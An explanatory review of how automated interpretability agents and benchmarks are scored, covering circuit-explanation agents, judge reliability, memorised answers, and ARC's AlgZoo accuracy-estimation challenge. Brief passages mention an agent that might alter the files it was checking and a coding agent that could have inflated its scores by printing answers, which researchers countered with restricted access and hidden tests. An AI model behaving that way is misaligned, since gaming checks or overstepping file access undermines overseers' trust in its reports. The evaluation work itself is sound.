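The best agent, built on GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Its results on string functions depended heavily on the scoring method. Its code was right for 23% of them, but its descriptions of the same functions scored 82%. If a function reverses a word and then changes every "a" to "b", the description "reverses the word" leaves out the second step, but it still identifies the right example if the other two show words in capitals. Similarly, when a factual function has an exception, only two of the ten sets test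 it, so a description that leaves it out can still get eight right.

FIND's functions are black boxes, so even a perfect description covers only their behaviour. To explain a circuit, an agent has to look inside.

### An agent against published circuits

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave an agent the components of six circuits that people had already explained, and asked for the role of each one. The circuits have between 8 and 64 components and come from models ranging from GPT-2 small to LLaMA-7B. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, had three main tools:

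- attention patterns, which show where a head is looking;
- the *logit lens*, which translates a component's output into the next words it would favour;
- activation patching, which is another name for resampling.

In each round, the agent interpreted its latest results, wrote down several hypotheses and designed more experiments. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped the components with similar roles. In a one-shot system used for comparison, the same model received a fixed set of results and wrote an explanation straight away.

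GPT-5 judged each explanation by choosing the published role that matched it best. The agent and the one-shot system both did fairly well, with similar results, but neither agreed consistently with the human experts.

In Haklay and colleagues' study, the agent tested its hypotheses on new sentences, for instance by replacing the people in an IOI sentence with a company and its client. The one-shot system could not run such experiments, and a score that compares only final answers gives no credit for them. Haklay and colleagues don't conclude that running experiments is useless. *The Story is Not the Science* describes an agent that examines the research process by re-running other researchers' code and checking their evidence. That agent also needs supervision, so its developers restricted its file access after finding that it might change the files it was checking, and they added another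 agent to verify its replication results.

Matching published roles can also be very easy. The Greater-Than circuit has two roles, one shared by all eight attention heads and the other by all four MLPs, so anyone who knew this could assign all 12 components correctly without an experiment. In the entity-tracking circuit, which retrieves the object in a given box, 40 of the 64 heads have the same published role, so assigning that role to every head would score 62.5%.

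The published roles may be wrong as well. Earlier researchers described one head in Pythia-160M's IOI circuit as a previous-token head, which attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages of ordinary text. The head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them. It might behave more regularly on IOI sentences, so this result does not quite refute the published role.

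The evidence from entity tracking is stronger. One attention head that is supposed to fetch the correct object attended most to that object in 17% of 500 examples, and its output favoured a wrong object in 66%. An agent that described this head accurately would probably lose marks.

### Memorised answers

Claude had already memorised at least one of the published answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the IOI circuit, without letting it run anything, it listed the heads by number and gave their roles, correctly naming all three heads that copy the right name to the output and all four that reduce attention to the repeated name. GPT-5, the judge, also reproduced parts of the circuit, with some mistakes.

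This would have been easy to miss, because Claude never mentioned during the experiments that it recognised the task, its explanations mostly avoided the paper's terminology, and its answers were not perfect. On entity tracking, it said it did not know the circuit, but then guessed an algorithm broadly like the published one. Guessing may therefore be a problem even for circuits a model has not memorised.

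To find out whether the systems used their evidence at all, Haklay and colleagues scrambled it. They mixed each experimental result with a randomly reordered copy of itself:

noisy result = (1 − α) × original + α × reordered

α is the weight given to a reordered copy of the result, so the result is intact when α is 0, and every value has moved from its original position when α is 1. Suppose a head's attention to three words is 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the reordered copy is 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. With α at 0.5, the system would receive 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1.

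Both systems got much worse at IOI once the noise level α rose above 0.7. They still had the sentences and each head's number, so a model that was only reciting the paper could have kept its score. This rules out pure recitation. Below 0.7 the noise made little difference. The systems may have relied partly on memory, or they may have picked out the real pattern despite the noise, since it stays the same across examples while the scrambling varies.

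### Scoring the groups by swapping heads

Haklay and colleagues propose a score that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging them should hardly affect the model. For each pair of heads, they exchange the weights that determine where the heads look (KQ), then separately those that determine what they copy (OV), and measure how much the model's next-word probabilities change:

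distance = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. A standard formula, the silhouette score, then tests whether the agent has grouped similar heads together. For each head it is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other heads in its group and b is the average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.4, the score is 0.75. A negative score means that the head is closer to another group than to its own.

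| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | One-shot, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

(Greater-Than is missing from the table. All its heads are in one group, so there is no other group to compare them with.)

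Both systems clearly beat random grouping but usually did worse than the human experts. Results varied a lot between runs, and the best run on acronyms scored 0.30, well above the score of the published groups. In four of the five circuits, groupings with a higher swap score tended to agree better with the published ones. In the fifth, IOI in Pythia-160M, there was almost no relationship.

The method doesn't evaluate the wording of an agent's explanations, so an agent could group the heads perfectly and describe every group wrongly. It would also treat two heads that barely affect the output as similar, whatever they compute. Haklay and colleagues present the score as a proof of concept that leaves several of their own objections unanswered. The score would also be of little use on small algorithmic networks, because a circuit with one head has nothing to group.

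### AgenticInterpBench

Khan and colleagues built their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, on 84 of InterpBench's circuits to avoid published explanations. They wrote a reference answer for each of the 163 components by tracing the component back to the program step it implements. Each answer consists of a short note and one of five tags.

| Tag | Type of component | Role | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
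| INDICATOR | MLP | Checks whether a token has some property | 15 |
| MAPPER | MLP | Transforms the value at each position | 72 |
| COMBINER | MLP | Merges two or more values into one | 33 |
| AGGREGATOR | Attention head | Summarises several positions, for example as a count | 32 |
| ROUTER | Attention head | Moves a value from one position to another | 11 |

Their own agent, HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), studies one component at a time. It observes the component, forms a hypothesis about its role, and tests the hypothesis by intervening on the network. If the test fails, it tries another hypothesis, up to three in total. It sees the five tags only after finishing all the components, so they can't influence its hypotheses.

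In one run on frac_prevs, HyVE compared the first MLP's outputs for different letters. The outputs for "x" were about 2.65 away from those for other letters, which were within 0.07 of one another. HyVE proposed that the MLP detects "x". To test this, it replaced the MLP's output for an "x" with the output for a "c". This produced 97% of the effect expected from changing the letter itself, and the reverse swap produced 99%. HyVE correctly chose the tag INDICATOR.

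### Two judges and the lower score

A program can check the tags, but the descriptions need a judge. Khan and colleagues used two, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which compared each description with the reference note and scored it 0 (wrong), 1 (partly right) or 2 (right). The benchmark takes the lower score and rescales it to run from 0 to 1, so scores of 2 and 1 give 0.5. The agent's summary of the whole task counts as right only if both judges mark it right.

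The researchers chose the lower score because they consider it worse to accept a false explanation than to undervalue an incomplete one. Using the lower score also limits favouritism, since both judges are among the models being tested. Each judge rated its own model's task summaries a little higher than the other judge did, but both ranked the four models in the same order.

Two people marked a sample of 68 descriptions and 40 task summaries without knowing which model had written them. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

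κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The two people's agreement was 0.83 on descriptions and 0.96 on task summaries. Agreement between the lower human score and the lower machine score was 0.76 on descriptions and 0.80 on task summaries, so the machine judges seem to be reasonable substitutes for people here. Judging whether a planned experiment would really test a hypothesis was much harder. The two people's agreement was only 0.37, and the researchers left this question out of the official scores.

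Human and model judges compare the description with the same reference note, so their agreement doesn't show that the note is right. In frac_prevs, one agent wrote that the averaging head attends more to positions containing "x". The researchers count this as partly wrong because they expect the head to attend evenly to all positions so far. But that expectation comes from the program, and InterpBench's training does not fix where a head attends. To know whether the agent was wrong, a judge would need to see the trained head's attention weights.

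### What the scores are worth

The table gives HyVE's results with four language models. The figures in brackets come from a version that skipped the validation stage and used its first hypothesis as the answer.

| Model | Tags right | Description score | Task summaries right | Code that ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% (70%) | 0.46 (0.45) | 63% (60%) | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% (73%) | 0.58 (0.51) | 75% (65%) | 93% |
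| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% (69%) | 0.59 (0.53) | 83% (69%) | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% (68%) | 0.25 (0.24) | 25% (24%) | 62% |

The tag scores look better than they are because the tags are easy to guess. Every head is an AGGREGATOR or a ROUTER, every MLP has one of the other three tags, and the agent has access to each component's type. Always answering AGGREGATOR for a head and MAPPER for an MLP would be right for 104 of the 163 components (32 heads and 72 MLPs), or 64%, without examining the network. Qwen's 67% is barely above this baseline, which is consistent with its poor descriptions. Claude's 79% is about 42% of the way from the baseline to a perfect score.

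This baseline is slightly unfair to the agents, because nobody told them which tags were most common. Picking at random from the possible tags for each type would score about 38%. But a language model might well guess that most small MLPs transform a value, so 64% seems the safer comparison.

The task summaries have a different problem, because an agent can get them right by inferring the task from examples, much as GPT-4 Turbo did on Michaud and colleagues' tasks. HyVE is given five examples of inputs and outputs and is instructed to trust them if they conflict with the mechanism it has found.

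Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running the same Claude model as HyVE but without HyVE's fixed stages. It performed a causal intervention on only 15 of them. On 12 it only observed the network, and on the other 4 it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network. Its task summaries were still right as often as HyVE's, 76.7% of the time. HyVE did better on tags and descriptions, so those scores do depend partly on examining the network.

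Validation helped some models more than others. Without it, Gemini's score on task summaries fell by 14 points and Claude's by 10. GPT-5.4's fell by only 3, which could be chance, since its score had a standard deviation of 4 points when the researchers repeated a smaller set of tasks. Human raters judged GPT-5.4's tests to be the best designed, but almost half of its code failed, so many of the tests produced no evidence.

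However, each model still gets most of its score without validation, so a high score is not evidence that the agent tested its explanation. Khan and colleagues say that even a correct first guess needs a causal test before anyone accepts it as a mechanism. Their scoring can't ensure this, because a lucky guess and a tested explanation get the same score if they use the same words.

### A circuit in Llama

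Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. No program exists for this circuit, so they worked out the roles of ten components with their own interventions. One head, for example, carries the first number to the end of the sum. Setting its output there to zero reduced the model's accuracy from 100% to 19%.

They deliberately included four components that look important but aren't. Applying the logit lens to the last MLP, for example, put the correct answer in the top five 57% of the time, but removing that MLP lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99%.

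Three people rated the descriptions:

| Model | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini had the best description and task scores on the benchmark, but it got only one of the ten components right in this test. Khan and colleagues found that it often mistook a component whose output resembled the answer for one that helped to produce it. Agents get little practice in avoiding this mistake on the benchmark, because nearly every component they are given does something. The four decoys can't fully explain this result, because even if Gemini got all of them wrong, it must also have got some of the other six components wrong.

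Ten components from one circuit are too few to rank the models, and the reference roles come from another human analysis, which has the weaknesses that Haklay and colleagues describe. Still, a few disputed labels are unlikely to explain why the model that had ranked first scored only 1 out of 10 here. A good score on small algorithmic circuits evidently doesn't guarantee good explanations of a large model.

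### Putting an explanation to use

Other researchers have tried to rely less on comparing descriptions. Much of this work concerns the features that sparse autoencoders extract from a model's activity. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, describe an agent that explains single features and revises its explanations after testing them against adversarial examples. Explaining a feature is a smaller task than explaining a circuit because the agent doesn't have to say how the parts work together.

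*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) reverses the task. It gives the agent a concept, such as Portuguese, and the agent must find the feature that represents that concept among 131,072 candidates in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model. The agent answers with the feature's number, so there is no description to score. The benchmark checks whether the feature responds to Portuguese text but not, say, to English text about Portuguese. It also artificially strengthens the feature and checks whether this moves the model's writing towards the concept.

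Across ten agents and 20 concepts, the best score for telling the texts apart was 92.9 out of 100, close to the 98.9 for features chosen by experts. For steering the model's writing, the best agent scored 31.5, compared with 57.8 for the experts' features. The agents were much better at finding features that accompany a concept than features that control it, which resembles Gemini's trouble with Llama. Part of the experts' lead in steering may come from their use of a public list of features already used for that purpose, which supplied some of their choices. This benchmark also relies partly on a language model judge, because GPT-4o rates the steered text.

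A score can also favor explanations that work better for an automated scorer than for a human reader. *automating interpretability with agents 2*, a forum post, compares an agent with Delphi, a library that has a language model explain features from examples and scores the explanations automatically. The agent was meant to fix explanations that were wrong or unreadable, but its explanations only matched Delphi's scores. Explanations by human experts with a full set of tools scored lower than both. The experts may have been worse at the task, but the scoring may also undervalue what makes an explanation useful to a person.

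Another way to score an explanation is to test whether a reader can use it. *AGENTIC-IMODELS* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that predict a number from a table of data. A language model sees only a printed description of the fitted model, such as y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01, and must answer questions about the fitted model's behaviour. In this example, if asked for the prediction when x₀ is 2 and the other inputs are 0, it should answer 5.97. The researchers used these scores to guide a coding agent that designs new models, so the agent could have raised its scores by printing the answers in the description. They told the agent not to do this and, as a check, hid 157 of the 200 tests from it.

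The same idea would suit circuits. A benchmark could give an agent's explanation of frac_prevs to a second model, tell it that the marks have been replaced with those from another string, and ask it to predict the new outputs. Running the real network with the same swap would show whether the prediction is right. HyVE already uses swaps like this to test its own hypotheses, but AgenticInterpBench doesn't score the predictions.

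## Testing understanding of trained networks that have no answer key

Predictions can also replace the reference answer altogether. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of RNNs and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters (weights). ARC trained them in the ordinary way on four families of simple algorithmic tasks. Nobody chose their mechanisms, so the collection has no reference circuits or programs. The largest network that ARC's researchers think they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They have put substantial effort into one with 432 but have not fully understood it.

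Both belong to the family that ARC has studied longest, in which an RNN reads a sequence of numbers and outputs the position of the second largest. For the sequence 3, 1, 5, 2, the right answer is the first position.

Other groups publish small trained networks for people to reverse-engineer. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, for example, has a new one most months, such as a network that counts the distinct symbols in a sequence of ten. The solution to such a puzzle is a description of an algorithm, and someone has to judge whether it is right, whereas the solution in AlgZoo is the network's accuracy, a number that anyone can check.

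### Deducing accuracy from the weights

The easy way to find a network's accuracy is to run it on random inputs and count the correct answers. A *mechanistic estimate* must instead be deduced from the network's structure. ARC holds that explaining a network trained to do well on some measure amounts to giving a mechanistic estimate of that measure.

The estimate may still involve running the network on a few inputs, but it may not assume that the other inputs behave the same way. Suppose a network outputs 0 or 1, has 1,000 possible inputs, and outputs 1 on the first hundred that someone tries. A sampler would estimate the average output as 1. Someone who has found no structure in the network, and so has no reason to favour either output on the other 900, must say

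(100 × 1 + 900 × 1/2) / 1,000 = 0.55

If the network always outputs 1, its weights should contain a reason for this, and the estimate can reach 1 only by using that reason.

Estimates can be very crude. A network that chooses among ten positions might be right 10% of the time, for all anyone knows before looking at it. ARC therefore scores an estimate by its squared error for a given amount of computing, and compares it with sampling. For a network with accuracy p, the average squared error of sampling with N inputs is

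p(1 − p) / N

The 432-parameter network is right 95.3% of the time, so estimating its accuracy from 100 samples gives a typical error of about 2.1 percentage points, and using 10,000 samples reduces that to about 0.2. Each run takes fewer than 3,000 multiplications, so sampling takes little compute and is hard to outperform.

ARC's conjecture that mechanistic estimates can always keep up is called the *matching sampling principle*. As Eric Neyman (2025) puts it in *ARC progress update*, every network design should have an estimator, and every set of weights should have an explanation no longer than the weights themselves, such that for any chosen tolerance ε the estimator meets three conditions:

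- It takes no longer than running the network on about 1/ε² inputs.
- Its average squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is the error that sampling with 1/ε² inputs would have.
- It is mechanistic.

In this version, an explanation could pass by just containing the answer. Neyman prevents this by giving the network a second input, called the context, and requiring a single explanation to work well on average over random contexts. An explanation that contained only one number would then fail.

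The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also considered asking for proofs instead of estimates. A proof must allow for the worst possible interaction between parts of the network, even parts that hardly interact in practice, so short proofs tend to give weak guarantees. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes assuming that there is no structure until someone points some out, much as most people would guess that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros without being able to prove it. For a small transformer that finds the largest of several numbers, an estimate of this kind came much closer to the true accuracy than the lower bounds other researchers had proved. However, the discovery of further structure may overturn the estimate.

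### Surprise accounting

Squared error shows whether an estimate is good, but not whether it uses everything there is to understand. For that, ARC uses *surprise accounting*, which measures in bits how much remains unexplained:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first part counts the facts in the explanation that are true for no apparent reason. A fact that was equally likely to be true or false adds one bit. The second part measures how unlikely the network's behaviour still looks to someone who knows the explanation.

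ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Its two halves read the same eight inputs, and a final OR gate combines their outputs. The circuit outputs "true" for all 256 possible combinations of inputs, which looks like a remarkable coincidence.

| What the explanation points out | Bits for the explanation | Bits still unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
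| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR | 23 | 0 | 23 |

In the second row, an OR gate gives "true" three quarters of the time on random inputs, so each of the 256 outputs takes log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415 bits to specify instead of one. The third row hardly improves the total, because its 15 extra bits explain only about 15 bits more. But the last step builds on it by showing that one half is the exact negation of the other. Since a statement or its negation is always true, this leaves nothing unexplained.

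ARC speaks of full understanding when the total surprise is no greater than the amount of optimisation, measured in bits, that went into producing the behaviour. For example, a network that training picked out of about a thousand equally likely candidates has had ten bits of optimisation. A low total therefore doesn't by itself show that the search is complete.

A lookup table therefore counts as an explanation if no other explanation has a lower total. The four memorised tables that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found in Casper's transformer might, by this standard, be as good an explanation of that network as exists, although nobody has calculated the totals.

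### The network with ten parameters

The smallest example that ARC works through reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and outputs the position of the smaller, which is the second largest of two. Its memory holds two numbers, p and q, both starting at zero. Rescaling them changes nothing about the outputs, and ARC uses this freedom to make the input weights exactly 1 and −1. After the first number the memory is

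p = max(0, x₀)
q = max(0, −x₀)

and after the second it is

new p = max(0, −ap + bq + x₁)
new q = max(0, cp − dq − x₁)

Here a and d are between 0 and 1, while b and c are at least 1. The last four weights turn the memory into a score for each position. Written as a single difference, with r and s both positive,

Δ = score of second position − score of first position = s × (new q) − r × (new p)

The network is right if Δ is negative when x₁ is larger and positive when x₀ is larger.

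Because max(0, ...) switches each memory number on or off, Δ follows different linear formulas in different regions of the input plane, three where x₀ is positive and three where x₀ is negative.

| Where x₁ lies | Memory in use | Δ | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well above x₀ | p only | Negative | Always |
| Close to x₀ | p and q | a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ | Almost always |
| Well below x₀ | q only | Positive | Always |

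All the errors come from the middle row. If a₀ and a₁ were equal, Δ would be proportional to x₀ − x₁ and the network would never be wrong. In the trained network they differ by about 1 part in 2,048, so the network changes its answer along a line tilted slightly from x₀ = x₁ and is wrong between the two lines.

The inputs come from a normal distribution that favours no direction in the plane, so the error rate is the share of a full circle that lies between the lines. A slope that is off by 1/2,048 tilts the line by half that angle, and there are two such wedges, one for positive x₀ and one for negative:

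error rate ≈ 2 × (1/4,096) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000

This estimate is very close to the measured rate. Computing it took a handful of operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise. The analysis also shows how to bring the network to 100% accuracy, by setting a, b, c and d to 1 and every output weight to 1 or −1 with its sign unchanged.

ARC's surprise accounting for this explanation has three entries:

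- 14 bits for checking the signs of all ten weights, and whether each of a, b, c and d is above or below 1 in size.
- 4 bits for checking which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in each of the four outer regions.
- 22 bits for finding that a₀ and a₁ agree to 1 part in 2¹¹ in both middle regions, at 11 bits each.

The total is 40 bits, with almost nothing left unexplained. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the optimisation that training applied, since training probably had to bring those coefficients together. ARC is fairly comfortable calling the result a full understanding.

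The four bits in the middle entry look unnecessary. In the outer regions only one memory number is in use, so the sign of Δ follows from the signs already checked, and the positions of the regions follow from whether a, b, c and d are above or below 1. Without those four bits, the total could be 36. The difference is small, but it shows that the count depends on how carefully someone writes the explanation, and ARC has only a rough idea of the number the count should match.

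### Thirty-two parameters, then 432

Checking every region worked because there were only six. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth. ARC would not accept the same approach as an explanation of a much deeper network, because the total surprise would far exceed the number of bits needed to write down the weights.

The 32-parameter network finds the second largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. It is already deep enough that ARC's researchers did not want to rely on brute force, so they used approximate symmetries between parts of the network to reduce the number of separate checks. They produced two estimates that need different amounts of computing and are roughly as efficient as sampling. They are less sure than before that they fully understand the network, but their analysis let them build a version by hand with 99.99% accuracy.

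The 432-parameter network reads ten numbers and has a memory of 16. Here ARC looked for neurons with recognisable jobs and found a small group that receives almost nothing from the rest of the network. Reading the sequence 3, 1, 5, 2, four of its neurons would hold approximately these values:

| After reading | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 2: largest number before the newest | 0 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
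| Neuron 4: how far the newest number exceeds that | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Neuron 7: how far the newest falls short of the largest so far | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Neuron 6: the same, leaving out the number just before the newest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the last column, neuron 7 gives the largest number as 2 + 3 = 5, and neuron 6 gives the largest number excluding the previous one as 2 + 1 = 3. The previous number must therefore be the largest, and 3 must be the second largest. Neuron 1 works like neuron 6 but excludes the number before the previous one. ARC extended this idea to all ten positions in a hand-built network with 22 neurons, which is right 99% of the time.

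This would be a good start on a benchmark that scored descriptions of single neurons, but it has not led to an adequate estimate of the trained network's accuracy. Most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections and no obvious job. The hand-built network doesn't describe the trained one either, because ARC could not match most of their neurons. The weights in the group are also only approximately 1, −1 or 0, and the resulting errors grow as the features become more complicated. An estimate of how often the network fails would have to track these errors, which the analysis doesn't do.

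### The challenge, and why it involves noise

ARC asks researchers to design a method that mechanistically estimates this network's accuracy and matches the squared error of random sampling with the same amount of compute. ARC would consider success on most of the larger AlgZoo networks a major research breakthrough.

Testing one network is not enough, because an estimate might be close by luck, and anyone can find out that the network's accuracy is 95.3%. ARC's easy solution is to add random noise to the weights, enough to change the accuracy significantly, and average the squared error over many noisy copies. Suppose three copies have accuracies of 94%, 80% and 62%. Someone who answers 95.3% every time has an average squared error of 0.045, about the same as someone who estimates each copy's accuracy by running it on three or four inputs.

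A better test, though it takes more compute, is to train new networks from different random starting points and check whether the method predicts how well they work. AlgZoo includes five such networks with the same design. Noise damages a mechanism in ways that training never would, so a method could in principle predict that damage well but predict the performance of newly trained networks less well.

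### What a good estimate is worth

This criterion is appealing mainly because a program that merely solves the task scores badly on it. Such a program never makes a mistake, so it predicts that the 432-parameter network will be 100% accurate, which is 4.7 points too high. That error is no better than the typical error from estimating the accuracy by running the network on about 20 inputs. The pass criterion for MIPS could not penalise such a program, because it applied only to networks that made no errors.

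However, the protection is weak when a network is nearly perfect. For the ten-parameter network, guessing 100% is as accurate as an estimate from about 13,000 samples. Anyone could make that guess without seeing the weights, so the noisy copies matter even more for networks that work well.

Another weakness is that accuracy is a single number. Networks with different mechanisms, such as clock and pizza, can have the same accuracy, and an estimator doesn't have to state which mechanism a network uses. Neyman's random contexts would help, since an estimator would have to answer many questions about the same network. The AlgZoo challenge has only one question, but a tester could add others, such as how often the network is wrong when the largest number comes last.

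Most interpretability researchers would probably object that a good estimate need not be an explanation anyone can follow, and ARC accepts this. Neyman expects the structures inside networks to be too complex for humans to understand fully. He imagines explanations written in a formal language and read by an algorithm, which may be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible. The AlgZoo post describes ARC's approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'", but the summary of the ARC talk *Low probability estimation* suggests that the matching sampling principle could supply a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

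The disagreement is partly about purpose. ARC wants to estimate the chance that a model will do something catastrophic, which may be far too rare to show up in samples. Neyman gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million probability. Estimating its probability by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but someone who knew about the three conditions could measure each separately with about a million runs and multiply the results. This kind of estimate doesn't require an explanation that a person can read, but checking whether a tool was right to call a component a carry bit does. AlgZoo can't be used for that check, because even ARC doesn't know the right label for most of the neurons.

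The most serious difficulty may be defining "mechanistic". A researcher could make thousands of noisy copies of the network, measure their accuracies, and train a small model to predict accuracy from weights. The small model might beat sampling on new copies and use little compute, while revealing nothing about how the network works. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) would not count this method as mechanistic, but a researcher could not tell that from its squared error alone. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by an ARC researcher, admits that the term has no clear definition. The working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen, whether in the whole network, one of its neurons or anything calculated from them. This rule clearly excludes the small model, but applying it requires examining the method as well as its score.

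ARC also argues that large language models can easily do AlgZoo's tasks, so fully understanding these networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model. That seems right about difficulty, since anyone who can't fully explain a network with 432 weights is unlikely to fully explain one with billions. The argument applies less to researchers who want only a partial understanding of large models, and ARC thinks the field has put most of its effort there.

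### Progress since January 2026

Nobody appears to have met the challenge, but readers who commented on the post soon worked out more of the network. One found a simple formula, based on the two largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared, that closely fits the activity of four neurons. Another found that the network is always right if every number except the two largest is set to zero, which suggests that its errors come from interference by the smaller numbers. That reader then split the network's calculation into linear pieces, with one set for each pair of positions that the two largest numbers could occupy. Someone replied asking for an estimate of the network's accuracy based on patterns deduced from the weights rather than observed. The reader posted code in response, but was not sure that it met the request.

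ARC has made more progress on networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of an untrained MLP without running it on any inputs. They start from the known distribution of the inputs and calculate how each layer changes it, tracking the averages, the correlations between neurons and, for more precision, some measures of how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. With 256 neurons per layer, their best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 for four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

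The method did especially well on rare events. Its typical error was under 30% even for events so rare that sampling with a similar budget would produce one, on average, about once in a hundred runs.

None of this carries over directly to AlgZoo. Wu and colleagues list narrow networks, very deep networks and trained networks as open problems, and the 432-parameter network is trained, has only 16 neurons and applies them ten times. It also uses the same weights at every step. Neyman expects this to make even random RNNs much harder than random MLPs, because reused weights can produce far more intricate structure. Wu and colleagues think an estimator for a trained network will probably need a record of how training changed the weights, as well as the finished network.

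ARC has since started a public contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, with the platform AIcrowd, but it too is about random MLPs. Its first phase had closed by August 18, 2026, according to *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's survey of the methods entrants used.

The missing step is to find the structure that training has put into a network and use it to make a better estimate. *A Mike's-Eye View*, by an ARC researcher, says that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind. It says that good examples on simple models would be a big win, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

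## Controls that separate reading the network from solving the task

A tool may produce a correct program, label or estimate by reading the network's weights, or by knowing the task well enough to guess, and its score doesn't show which. Controls help a designer find out. Some give the same test to a solver that can't see the weights, and others change the network so that a guess based on the task is wrong. The easiest controls to run need no new networks, and the hardest need networks that nobody outside the benchmark has seen.

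### Solvers that can't see the weights

The easiest control to run is to give a language model the task's inputs and outputs but not the network. Its score is what a tool could get from behaviour alone. GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 of Michaud and colleagues' 62 tasks this way, so solving 30 would not be evidence that a tool had used the network.

The control fails if the solver is handicapped, as GPT-4 Turbo was with only ten positions per task. The solver should be a current model and get as many examples as the tool does. If the baseline is high, the score can't show whether the tool guessed.

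Scoring a guesser that knows only the architecture (the number of layers and which components are heads or MLPs) takes little extra work. Such a guesser could get 64% of the tags right on Khan and colleagues' benchmark. This control identifies questions whose answers mostly follow from the type of component.

A designer can easily overlook clues in the architecture. For example, the size of a network compiled with Tracr is a clue to its program, so a guesser that ignored size would set the baseline too low. Padding every network to the same size would remove this clue.

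### Random labels for probes

A probe can be accurate because the network represents a property or because the probe has learned the task. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) used random labels to separate the two. The probes read the internal values of ELMo, an early language model, and labelled each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo is unlikely to represent these labels, so a probe can do well only by memorising each word's label.

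selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real task, but the large MLP could have learned almost any labelling. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because the identity of each word is easier to access there.

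Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as the baseline for probes, but it has critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task is unlike the real task because its best solution is pure memorisation. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb in the real task, but it always has the same label in the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially on a network with random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on the network as well as the probe.

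The random-label control can fail completely on small algorithmic networks. The compiled frac_prevs network keeps a separate dimension for each of its four letters, so a linear probe on the residual stream could learn any labelling of the letters perfectly. The probe's selectivity for "is this an x?" would therefore be zero, even though the first MLP computes the answer. Random labels are useful only if the vocabulary is too large for the probe to memorise.

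### Random weights

A designer can also run the tool on a network with the same architecture and random weights. If the tool still returns a sorting program, the program didn't come from the network.

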